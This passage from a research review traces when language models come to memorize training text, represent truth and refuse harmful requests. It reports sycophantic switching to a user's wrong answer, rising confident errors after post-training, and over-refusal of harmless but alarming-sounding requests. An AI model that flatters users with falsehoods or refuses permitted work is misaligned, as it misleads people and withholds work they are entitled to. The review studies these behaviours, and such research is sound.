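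Because the team could not replay all 143,000 steps, they simulated one update at each checkpoint they studied, on a batch of other training text with the passage added. This shows how the passage would affect the model if it came up at that point in training.

Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, but alignment differed much more. A passage's alignment with its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages through most of training, about 0.25 for recollected ones, and about 0.18 for the controls. So the update from a recited passage was unusually effective at lowering the loss on that passage.

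Training on other text slightly raised the loss on recited passages. The alignment between these passages and updates from other text turned negative from step 256 and kept falling until the end of training. Weight decay also raised the loss slightly, so the model had to train on the passages repeatedly to retain them. For recollected passages, alignment with other updates stayed near zero, so learning other things has little effect on such a passage once the model has learned it.

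This is a plausible account of why some rare passages last, but it partly follows from how the passages were chosen. A rare passage could enter the recollected group only if the finished model could still reproduce it, so any that later training had erased would have been counted as controls. The calculation also leaves out the optimizer's momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, because Pythia's checkpoints don't include it.

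The loss of memorized passages was concentrated in the lowest layers. It was smaller in larger models, which fits earlier evidence that they forget less.

To test causation, the team zeroed the weights in the finished 1B model that had contributed most to learning the memorized passages. When they chose the weights using only information from the first 2,000 steps, zeroing one in 5,000 brought the number of extractable passages close to zero. With information from later in training, zeroing one in 50,000 was enough, and the loss on control passages rose only modestly. The result suggests that the storage sites form early. But it doesn't show that the model has lost the content, because the team chose the weights using the same passages on which they tested the effect, and they counted a passage as removed if the model got a single token wrong.

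### Forecasting what a full run will memorize

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues introduced the question of whether a developer can tell from an early checkpoint which passages the finished model will recite. They predicted that the finished model would have memorized a passage if the checkpoint already had. The results were mostly discouraging, and they were nearly the same for the 12B and 6.9B Pythia models.

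| Share of the run completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Precision is the share of predicted passages that the finished model had memorized. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorized passages that were predicted from the checkpoint. At 16% of the way through training, precision was about 92%, but recall was 50%.

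For safety, failing to predict memorization is worse than a false alarm. With a false alarm, the developer may discard a cheap, partly trained model, but a miss means paying for a full run and ending up with a model that leaks its training text. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code, which the published version corrected. Smaller models were no better than partly trained ones for predicting what the 12B model would memorize. A fully trained 70M model had memorized only 20% of what the 12B model memorized, and even the 6.9B model only 80%.

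Eichin and colleagues improve on this without waiting for full extraction. They used a linear classifier to separate the 64 memorized passages from the 64 controls, based on each passage's loss, sensitivity, update size and alignments at one checkpoint. At step 10,000, or 7% of the run, the classifier was 90.6% accurate for the 1B model, compared with 84.4% using loss alone and 50% for guessing. By step 40,000, it reached 96.1%.

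The extra measurements helped more in the largest model. A large model predicts all text fairly well, so a low loss is weaker evidence of memorization. For the 6.9B model at step 10,000, accuracy was 88.3% with the extra measurements and 77.3% without them, a difference of 14 passages out of 128.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, which came from a large-scale search of the training data. Half of Eichin and colleagues' passages were memorized, whereas the share in real training data is tiny. If that share were 1% and a classifier were right 90% of the time on both memorized and unmemorized passages, then out of 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 990. A developer checking a short list of sensitive documents could tolerate that rate of false alarms. Screening a whole training set would be much harder, and Eichin and colleagues say that computing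 their measurements at that scale is infeasible. They present the classifier as a check on their explanation, and forecasting memorization for a full dataset remains an open problem.

### Does it matter when a passage comes up?

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues on the Pythia team concluded that training order has little effect on what a model memorizes. They had expected later text to be easier to extract, since the model has had less time to absorb it into more general knowledge. They tested the 12B Pythia model on the opening of every training sequence and counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512. The counts closely matched a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events occur at random at a constant rate. The team also concluded that developers could not protect sensitive documents by moving them to the start or end of training.

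The check was not very sensitive to a small trend. It tested whether the overall spread of the counts matched a Poisson distribution, not whether later batches had higher counts. If batches averaged five memorized passages and the rate rose steadily by a fifth over the run, the variance of the counts would be less than 2% higher than with a constant rate.

Later work used finer measures and did find an effect. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, asked how much better a model predicts a passage *because* it trained on it. They borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

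$$\tau_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

$\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the passages that the model trained on at step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ is the same average for held-out passages that it never trained on. If the average rises by 10 after step $g$ for the trained passages and by 6 for the held-out ones, then 6 of the 10 comes from general improvement and 4 from memorization. This method assumes that both averages would have risen equally if the model had not trained on the first group at step $g$.

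Lesci and colleagues applied this to about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones, over the first pass through Pythia's deduplicated data. They call the resulting grid of values, one for each training step and later checkpoint, a memorization profile. Memorization measured right after the model trained on a passage was stronger early in the run and followed the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. At the end of the first pass, memorization was strongest for the most recent text, and the team could no longer detect any for many earlier passages. They suggest that the large early updates make the model memorize new text strongly but also forget older text, while the smaller late updates cause less forgetting.

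Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the same preference for recent text and used it to identify which base model somebody had fine-tuned. They correlated the likelihood a model assigns to training passages with the order in which training used them. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Traces of pretraining order therefore usually survive fine-tuning. The effect on any single passage is small and noisy, so the test pools many passages.

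In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues accept that later text leaves a stronger trace. They add that models are most "absorbent" 10–20% of the way into training, and suggest that earlier models lack the language skills to store a passage while later ones have more text competing for space. For this they cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which measured the success of membership inference attacks rather than recitation. These attacks try to tell whether a given text was in the training data, for instance from an unusually low loss. Duan and colleagues ran them on text from each checkpoint's latest 100 steps. Success started near chance, rose within "the next few thousand steps" and then declined. A few thousand steps is less than 10% of Pythia's run, so this description suggests a peak somewhat earlier than 10–20%.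 The signal is also weak, since attacks on finished models rarely did much better than guessing.

*LLM360* (2023) found that Amber, an open model with public checkpoints, memorizes more as training goes on, and that each checkpoint scores highest on the data it saw most recently. Scores for older data dipped slightly and then rose again. The position paper also reports a spike in memorization at the end of training, citing work on Amber, but the spike *LLM360* describes is in the distribution of scores, where many passages have a perfect 1. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* provides better evidence of a late change. It found a sudden increase in reconstruction in Pythia 12B at about 86% of training, before which growth in the number of memorized passages had been slowing.

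Most of these results fit together once one separates how strongly a model absorbs a passage from how much it retains later.

| Study | Measure | Time of measurement | Text with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues (Pythia) | exact match on 32 tokens | end of run | no clear difference |
| Lesci and colleagues | gain in log-likelihood from training | right after training on the text | early, when the learning rate is high |
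| Lesci and colleagues | same | end of first pass | most recent |
| Duan and colleagues | membership inference | within 100 steps | early, after a short warm-up |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | likelihood against training order | finished and fine-tuned models | later |
| *LLM360* | share of 32 tokens correct | ten checkpoints | most recent |

The original Pythia result still conflicts with the others. Lesci and colleagues attribute this to different measures and statistics, but repetition probably matters too. Text that passes the 32-token test often has many copies, and a passage copied throughout the training set has no single position that could matter. The forecasting results fit this explanation, since about 92% of the passages that Pythia 12B had memorized at 16% of the run were still extractable at the end. Lesci and colleagues instead averaged over ordinary passages from deduplicated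 data, where a single exposure has a small effect that later training can erase.

The Pythia team and Lesci and colleagues both advise developers to put sensitive text early in training, but for different reasons. The Pythia team wanted early checkpoints to reveal memorization in time to stop the run, while Lesci and colleagues expect the model to forget the text. Developers can reasonably hope the model will forget a document that occurs once, but if there are many copies, removing the duplicates is likely to help more than moving them.

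## When does a model learn to tell true statements from false ones, and to say the true ones?

A model could memorize the capital of every country without having a general way to tell true statements from false ones, and a model that could tell them apart might still write falsehoods. This section therefore considers separately when a model's activations come to distinguish true statements from false ones and when its answers become more truthful. The first change happens gradually during pretraining, roughly as the model learns facts. Most evidence on the second comes from post-training, where answers improve on some measures and get worse on others.

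### Why predicting text would lead a model to track truth

Many researchers have found a truth direction in language models, meaning a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics. It isn't obvious why one should exist, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, and web text contains many falsehoods that it must also predict.

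Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes that the first claim is false can better predict the second.

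The evidence from real text is fairly thin. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels follow what the article reports, so a true sentence such as "The minister did not resign" contributes a false event. Clustering of these events is therefore not quite the same as clustering of false claims.

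To study the idea without such complications, the team invented a tiny language. Every example has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute (such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo"). With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. Correct and random examples have the same style, so the model can only distinguish them by comparing $y$ with what it has memorized about $x$.

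Suppose the model has memorized every fact and now has to predict $y'$. If it ignores the first pair, it has to hedge, giving the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spreading the rest over all the others. If it checks the first pair, it can bet everything on the memorized answer after a true pair and spread its bets evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, the average reduction in loss from checking is the binary entropy of $\rho$:

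$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

At $\rho = 0.8$, hedging adds 0.32 bits to the loss on each true example and 2.32 bits on each false one, for an average of $0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 0.72$ bits. The gain from tracking truth is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true ($\rho = 0.5$), and falls to 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. A corpus that is nearly all true therefore gives the model only a small incentive to track truth.

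### Facts first, truth later

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this language, with 512 subjects and $\rho = 0.99$, learning went through two phases. The model memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted the memorized answer for $y'$ whether the first pair was true or false. A truth direction appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer after a false pair. The direction took longer to appear at higher values of $\rho$. It still appeared at 0.999, but never at exactly 1, where separating true from false would not improve the model's predictions.

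The team worked out why the facts come first, using a simplified version of the model whose weights are easy to interpret. Its attention layer adds together a contribution from $x$ and one from $y$:

$$\big(a\,e_{s(y)} - b\,e_x\big) + \big(c\,u_{g(x)} - d\,u_y\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and $s(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. The vectors $e$ represent tokens as inputs, the vectors $u$ represent them as predictions, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are positive numbers. If the pair is true, $s(y)$ is $x$ and $g(x)$ is $y$, so the terms in each bracket largely cancel. If the pair is false, they don't cancel in this way, and the sum is a longer vector.

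The model then applies layer normalization, which rescales every activation to the same length. After a true pair, the vector contains little besides the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and the model becomes confident. The model is less confident after a false pair because leftover terms take up much of the vector's length. The terms can cancel only once the model has learned which attribute goes with which subject.

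Small transformers trained on simple English sentences showed the same order, but the researchers had paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Such co-occurrence is therefore enough to produce a truth direction, but ordinary web text may not contain enough of it.

Tests on pretrained models partly fill that gap. In Llama 3 8B, the correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Adding the truth direction to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

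The team also tested checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. They placed factual statements after a context that was either all true or all false, and trained a probe at each checkpoint to tell the two kinds of context apart. They also measured how much more uncertain the model was about the next word after a false context than after a true one (the entropy gap).

| Pythia 6.9B step | Share of run | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC | Entropy gap |
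|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 2.1% | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 7.0% | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 14% | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 42% | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 83.5% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 100% | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases here, but the probe results look more like a single gradual rise. By step 20,000, the model had reached three quarters of its final score on facts, and the probe had reached about three quarters of its final gain over chance. At every checkpoint where the model knew most of the facts, it also had the truth signal. The researchers suggest that this is because a real model encounters new facts throughout training. The entropy gap is better evidence for a late phase, since it kept widening after the probe results had nearly levelled off.

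This is a preliminary test of one model. The probe scored 0.38 on the untrained network, well below chance, so single values are noisy. Pretraining checkpoints can also switch back and forth between what is true and what merely sounds true. The team found no sign that layer normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia, as it does in the toy model. Pythia's signal instead builds up over many layers. The toy model is best read as one way a truth direction could form.

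### One truth direction or several?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked that truth probes don't produce the distinction between true and false statements themselves. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using statements about animals. All four had an AUC of 1.0 with the model's pretrained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights, so the model learned the distinction for these statements during training.

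It's less clear that the probes detect truth in general. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. In Llama 2 7B, the probes did no better than chance on any of six topics. They beat chance on four topics in Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six only in the 70B Instruct model. Beating chance is a weak test, and these are different models, not checkpoints of one model. Still, the trend suggests that a consistent truth direction takes more training or more capacity than one that works only for a narrower range of statements.

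A probe's accuracy also depends on the depth of the layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes in early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were almost perfect on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" but misclassified almost every negated sentence. Probes in the middle layers didn't have this problem, so the early probes had probably picked up a surface feature that happened to match truth in affirmative sentences.

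Even in the later layers, probes did worse on statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on the same task had an AUC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57. Probes that worked on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. The truth direction also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question.

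In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the successes and failures by arguing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of truth and others for only one. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others.

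The exception was what the researchers call sycophantic lying. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user had claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did barely better than chance on these cases, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data did well on every kind of statement, so a general direction exists, even though training a probe on one kind of statement doesn't identify it.

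"Lie" may be too strong a word here. A model that changes its answer because a mathematician disagrees might have been persuaded. If so, a probe that detects no falsehood could be right.

A general truth direction may also have little effect on what the model says. Ying and colleagues found that steering Llama 8B along narrow directions mostly made correct answers slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them slightly less probable.

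These limits make the claim that "the model represents truth by step 20,000" too broad. The Pythia probe dates a signal only for simple facts. None of these studies followed negation, counting or sycophantic falsehood through pretraining, and the results on finished models suggest that a truth signal for these cases could appear later or not at all.

### What post-training changes inside the model

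*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence of base models with those of their post-trained versions. Its main example was Llama 3.1 8B, which it compared with Meta's Instruct version and the Tülu 3 version after SFT.

To locate knowledge, the researchers used activation patching. They put single activations from a true statement into a run on a false one and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the information that determines the verdict is located. The maps for base and post-trained models were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model also worked when inserted into a post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations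 of facts and add some new ones.

The truth direction hardly changed between the base and Instruct models either. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model was 95.9% accurate when applied to the Instruct model, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the Instruct model itself. Across six topics, the two probes' accuracies never differed by more than four percentage points. Steering with the base model's direction switched the Instruct model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as well as steering with the Instruct model's own direction.

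Refusal was different. The Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while the base model's direction made the Instruct model refuse only 8%. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes this direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. That conclusion is slightly too broad, because the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

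Entropy neurons make a model more or less certain without changing which token it prefers. Base and post-trained models in the study had mostly the same entropy neurons, so changes in these neurons probably don't explain why post-trained models are more confident.

Ying and colleagues found a larger change in how models represent truth, but only for sycophantic falsehood. They trained probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements and tested them on cases where the model had switched to the user's answer. The probes had an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The directions had also moved further apart, and results were similar for Qwen models.

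The two studies are compatible, because Du and colleagues tested only plain statements of fact. Post-training seems to leave the representation of simple facts unchanged while moving the representation of sycophantic falsehoods away from that of other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It could equally be a side effect of whatever makes chat models more sycophantic, and we can't identify which stage of post-training is responsible by comparing only the start and end.

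### Do the answers become more truthful?

The usual test of truthful output is TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports TruthfulQA scores for two open models at each training stage, along with scores on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. Both tests were multiple choice.

| Stage | OLMo 2: TruthfulQA | OLMo 2: MMLU | Tülu 3: TruthfulQA | Tülu 3: MMLU |
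|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% | 56% | 41% | 64% |
| After SFT | 45% | 56% | 50% | 63% |
| After DPO | 47% | 58% | 49% | 63% |
| Final model | 45% | 57% | 48% | 64% |

TruthfulQA scores rose by seven to nine points at SFT and then stayed about level. With 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the later changes could easily be noise. MMLU scores hardly changed, which suggests that SFT affected the models' answers more than their factual knowledge.

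The switch to chat templates at this point may account for part of the rise. MMLU scores stayed flat despite the same switch, which is some evidence that the format had little effect.

A higher TruthfulQA score does not necessarily mean a more honest model. TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts, while honesty, in the sense that matters for safety, means that a model's statements match what it represents as true. A model that learned a misconception from its training text and repeats it fails the test without being dishonest. A model could also do well by learning that the unpopular answer to questions of this type is usually correct. To find out when honesty appears during training, researchers would have to use a probe at each checkpoint to read what the model represents as true, and compare that with what it says.

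TruthfulQA can also miss large changes in how often a model makes things up. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B once on human-written conversations and once on a version with the facts the base model couldn't recall removed. The two models scored 54.4% and 55.5% on TruthfulQA, but 34% and 76% for factuality when writing short biographies.

The same biography test shows how factuality changed during the post-training of OLMo 3 7B Instruct. Each checkpoint wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic pipeline split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

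| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | People it declined to describe | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 34.7 |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 66.3 |
| After RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 72.4 |

FActScore, the main measure, is the average share of supported claims per person. A refusal counts as fully supported, so a model that declined every request would score 100. Refusals account for about 46 of the final model's 72.4 points, so the doubling of the score greatly overstates how much the biographies improved.

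The model still improved, because the number of supported claims stayed about the same while the number of unsupported ones fell from roughly 10,500 after SFT to 4,500 after RLVR. So the model mostly stopped writing about people it would have got wrong, which is closer to honesty than picking the right option on TruthfulQA. But on a second set of 500 topics, including computing, finance and geography, the share of supported claims barely changed, from 77.9% after SFT to 78.5% after RLVR.

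SFT itself may partly cause the low starting point. If the example responses contain facts that the base model never learned, fine-tuning trains the model to state things it doesn't know. Becker and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3 4B by changing the share of known facts in the responses while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. With only known facts, 51.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and it declined to describe 214 people. With half known and half unknown, the figures fell to 39.5% and 13. With only unknown facts, they were slightly lower still, at 39.1% and 4, so in this experiment a half share of unknown facts was enough to teach the model to guess.

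Post-training can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked the Tülu 3 checkpoints 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. Confident wrong answers rose at every stage, from 0.28% of questions for the base model to 1.16% after SFT, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after RLVR. Confident right answers also rose, from 6.5% to 24.6%, so much of the increase in confident errors reflects a general rise in confidence. But confidence also became a less reliable sign of accuracy, as about 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 13% of the final model's.

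Huang and colleagues tested whether chat templates were responsible for the confident errors by giving three other post-trained models the same plain prompts as their base models. The errors became less common but were still 4 to 14 times as frequent as in the base models. These results call for some caution because two of the paper's tables disagree about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy on the questions. The direction of the Tülu 3 trend is probably right. It doesn't contradict the TruthfulQA scores, because a model can avoid more popular misconceptions and still be too confident in its guesses about obscure facts.

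A model can also be truthful or untruthful about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation of its own answer helps predict what it will do in other cases. For Olmo 3, this predictive benefit was flat or fell between the pretraining checkpoints and the finished base model, then generally rose in post-training. It was highest in the 32B reasoning model after the longest run of RLVR. The exception to the post-training rise was SFT on the Instruct data, which made the model's explanations less useful than those of the starting checkpoint.

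## When does refusal of harmful requests appear?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline. It could easily learn to do the first without the second, because predicting web text trains a model to tell a crime report from a recipe but does little to train it to decline to write either. The two abilities seem to appear at different times. In the one model researchers have followed closely, most of the pretraining gain in recognizing harmful requests came within the first 1% of pretraining. Reliable refusal usually comes with SFT, though some base models also refuse, and it isn't fully clear why.

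### Recognizing a harmful request

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a filter that uses a model's own activations to flag harmful prompts before the model answers. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of every prompt and averaged these activations separately for harmful and harmless training prompts. The filter compares a new prompt's activation $h$ with each average $\mu$ using the distance

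$$d(h,\mu)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary. A difference therefore counts for less in a direction where activations vary a lot anyway. A weighted sum then combines the results from the most useful layers. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the filter also works on early checkpoints.

The team trained the filter on one collection of prompts, WildGuardMix, and tested it on eight. They report F1, which combines precision and recall in a single score out of 100. These are the average scores for OLMo 2 7B:

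| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Training tokens | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 150 | 1 billion | 50.1 |
| Step 1,000 | 5 billion | 54.2 |
| Step 3,000 | 13 billion | 64.5 |
| Step 10,000 | 42 billion | 72.1 |
| Step 50,000 | 210 billion | 76.9 |
| Step 400,000 | 1.68 trillion | 79.2 |
| Finished base model | about 5 trillion | 80.0 |
| After SFT | | 89.6 |
| After DPO | | 90.2 |
| Final assistant | | 90.2 |

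About three quarters of the gain during pretraining came in the first 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of all pretraining tokens. Social bias also formed within the first tens of billions of tokens.

The early scores are hard to interpret because F1 has no single chance level. Given the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the eight test sets, flipping a coin would score about 51 on average, but flagging every prompt would score about 71. The first checkpoint did no better than a coin, and even the 72 at 42 billion tokens could in principle come from a filter that flags nearly everything. The finished base model's score is better evidence that the model recognizes harmful prompts, because its filter flagged only about 11% of the ordinary instructions in another dataset, Alpaca.

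Post-training added another ten points, nearly all during SFT. Most of the gain came on prompts unlike those the filter had trained on. On WildGuardMix, which supplied the filter's training prompts, the score rose only from 84.7 to 88.6 during SFT, but on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it rose from 53.0 to 74.9. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models and found that the filter consistently generalized better with the tuned versions.

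SFT may have taught the model more about harm, or it may have moved existing information about harm to the last token of the prompt, the only token the filter uses. The assistant's answer begins right after that token, so a model that has learned to refuse needs the information there. The filter may also partly detect that the model is about to refuse.

### Moral content and the refusal direction

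*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked both moral content and refusal through the training of Olmo 3 7B. It is a single-author study, but it is the most direct attempt so far to determine when each appears.

To find directions for moral content, the study compared activations on morally loaded sentences with activations on neutral ones. For example, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in one sentence and slows down behind a cyclist in the other. The study used three datasets for this and got three directions. To find the refusal direction, it subtracted the average activation on requests that the assistant answers from the average on requests that it refuses. It found a precursor of this direction in the base model by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

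The study compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. The absolute value of their cosine is typically about 0.012, so even a small cosine can be well above chance.

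But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes accidental overlap more likely. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also drew random directions that match how the model's activations vary. For 95% of these, the cosine was below 0.070.

| Directions compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Moral content, step 1,000 and fully pretrained model | 0.869 | 30° |
| Moral content, end of pretraining and fully pretrained model | 0.999 | 3° |
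| Moral content, base model and after SFT | 0.757 | 41° |
| Refusal, precursor in base model and finished assistant | 0.155 | 81° |
| Matched random directions (95th percentile) | 0.070 | 86° |
| Typical pair of random directions | 0.012 | 89° |

The directions for moral content were close to their final form by step 1,000 and nearly reached it by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference optimization and reinforcement learning barely changed them after that. A probe distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones perfectly at all 25 checkpoints, so its accuracy does not show when the distinction formed.

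For refusal, by contrast, the base model's precursor direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the assistant's refusal direction. That is about twice the matched baseline, so the base model contained something related to the later refusal direction, but not much. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since separate halves of the prompts gave almost the same directions. Over 13 checkpoints late in base training, the precursor converged to its final direction without moving toward the assistant's refusal direction, and their cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely creates the refusal direction anew.

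That conclusion is plausible, but the study's headline comparison of 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the contrast. The 0.999 comes from comparing moral directions within pretraining, whereas the 0.155 comes from comparing directions before and after post-training. The before-and-after figure for moral content is 0.757, still far higher than 0.155.

The study averaged moral content over whole sentences but measured refusal at a chat-template token just before the answer. Post-training teaches the model what that token is for, so directions measured there may change a lot during post-training, regardless of which property they track.

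All 13 checkpoints come from the long-context stage at the end of base training, so the flat line doesn't show whether the precursor moved closer to the refusal direction earlier, for example when mid-training introduced instructions.

Work on other models also suggests that post-training changes the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models with three methods, and every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that a base model's refusal direction transfers poorly to Llama's Instruct version.

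If recognition comes early and refusal late, refusal may use some of what the model learned earlier. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much in Olmo 3 by taking 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and swapping parts of the activations between them. Swapping the part that carries moral content reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment, but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single direction that represents harm affected refusal about as much as swapping the moral content did. Refusal in Olmo 3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

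This causal test covers one model and few examples. The confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal runs from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moral content affected refusal about as much as it affected judgment, so the finding may be specific to Olmo 3.

### Refusal after each training stage

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested refusal directly by giving 60 harmful requests to the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. The base model refused very few, while the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR each refused nearly all of them. The refusal directions inside these later checkpoints were also closely aligned with that of the final checkpoint, so SFT seems to have established both the behavior and the direction.

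As Labunets notes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage. The model also refuses nearly everything in the test after SFT, which leaves little room for later improvement.

When refusal appears also depends on which requests researchers test, since a model can pass one refusal test at SFT and fail another at the end of training. AdvBench, the source of the 60 requests, consists of openly harmful instructions. Reblitz-Richardson used requests worded as similarly as possible but increasingly harmful in intent, from planning a household budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. Olmo 3 7B refused only about 17% of the most severe ones, even after all its post-training. The two tests were run on different models, so the requests may not explain the whole gap.

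Methods other than SFT can also produce refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained separate copies of base models with ordinary SFT, with SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a form of preference optimization that they applied directly to the base models. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of 420 harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The second is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

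| Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% / 6% | 34% / 60% | 7% / 43% | 1% / 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% / 0% | 31% / 36% | 8% / 1% | 0% / 32% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33% / 17% | 7% / 62% | 4% / 24% | 4% / 32% |

ORPO reduced harmful answers at least as much as the other two methods, without a separate SFT stage first. Refusal therefore seems to appear when a model first trains on examples of it, which in most released models happens during SFT. The comparison between methods is less reliable, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so required a different dataset.

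A model can give fewer harmful answers without refusing more often, particularly a base model, which may ramble or misunderstand the request. This could partly explain the Qwen3 base model's low rate of harmful answers. But it also refused 17% of the harmless requests, which suggests a real tendency to refuse.

### Base models that already refuse

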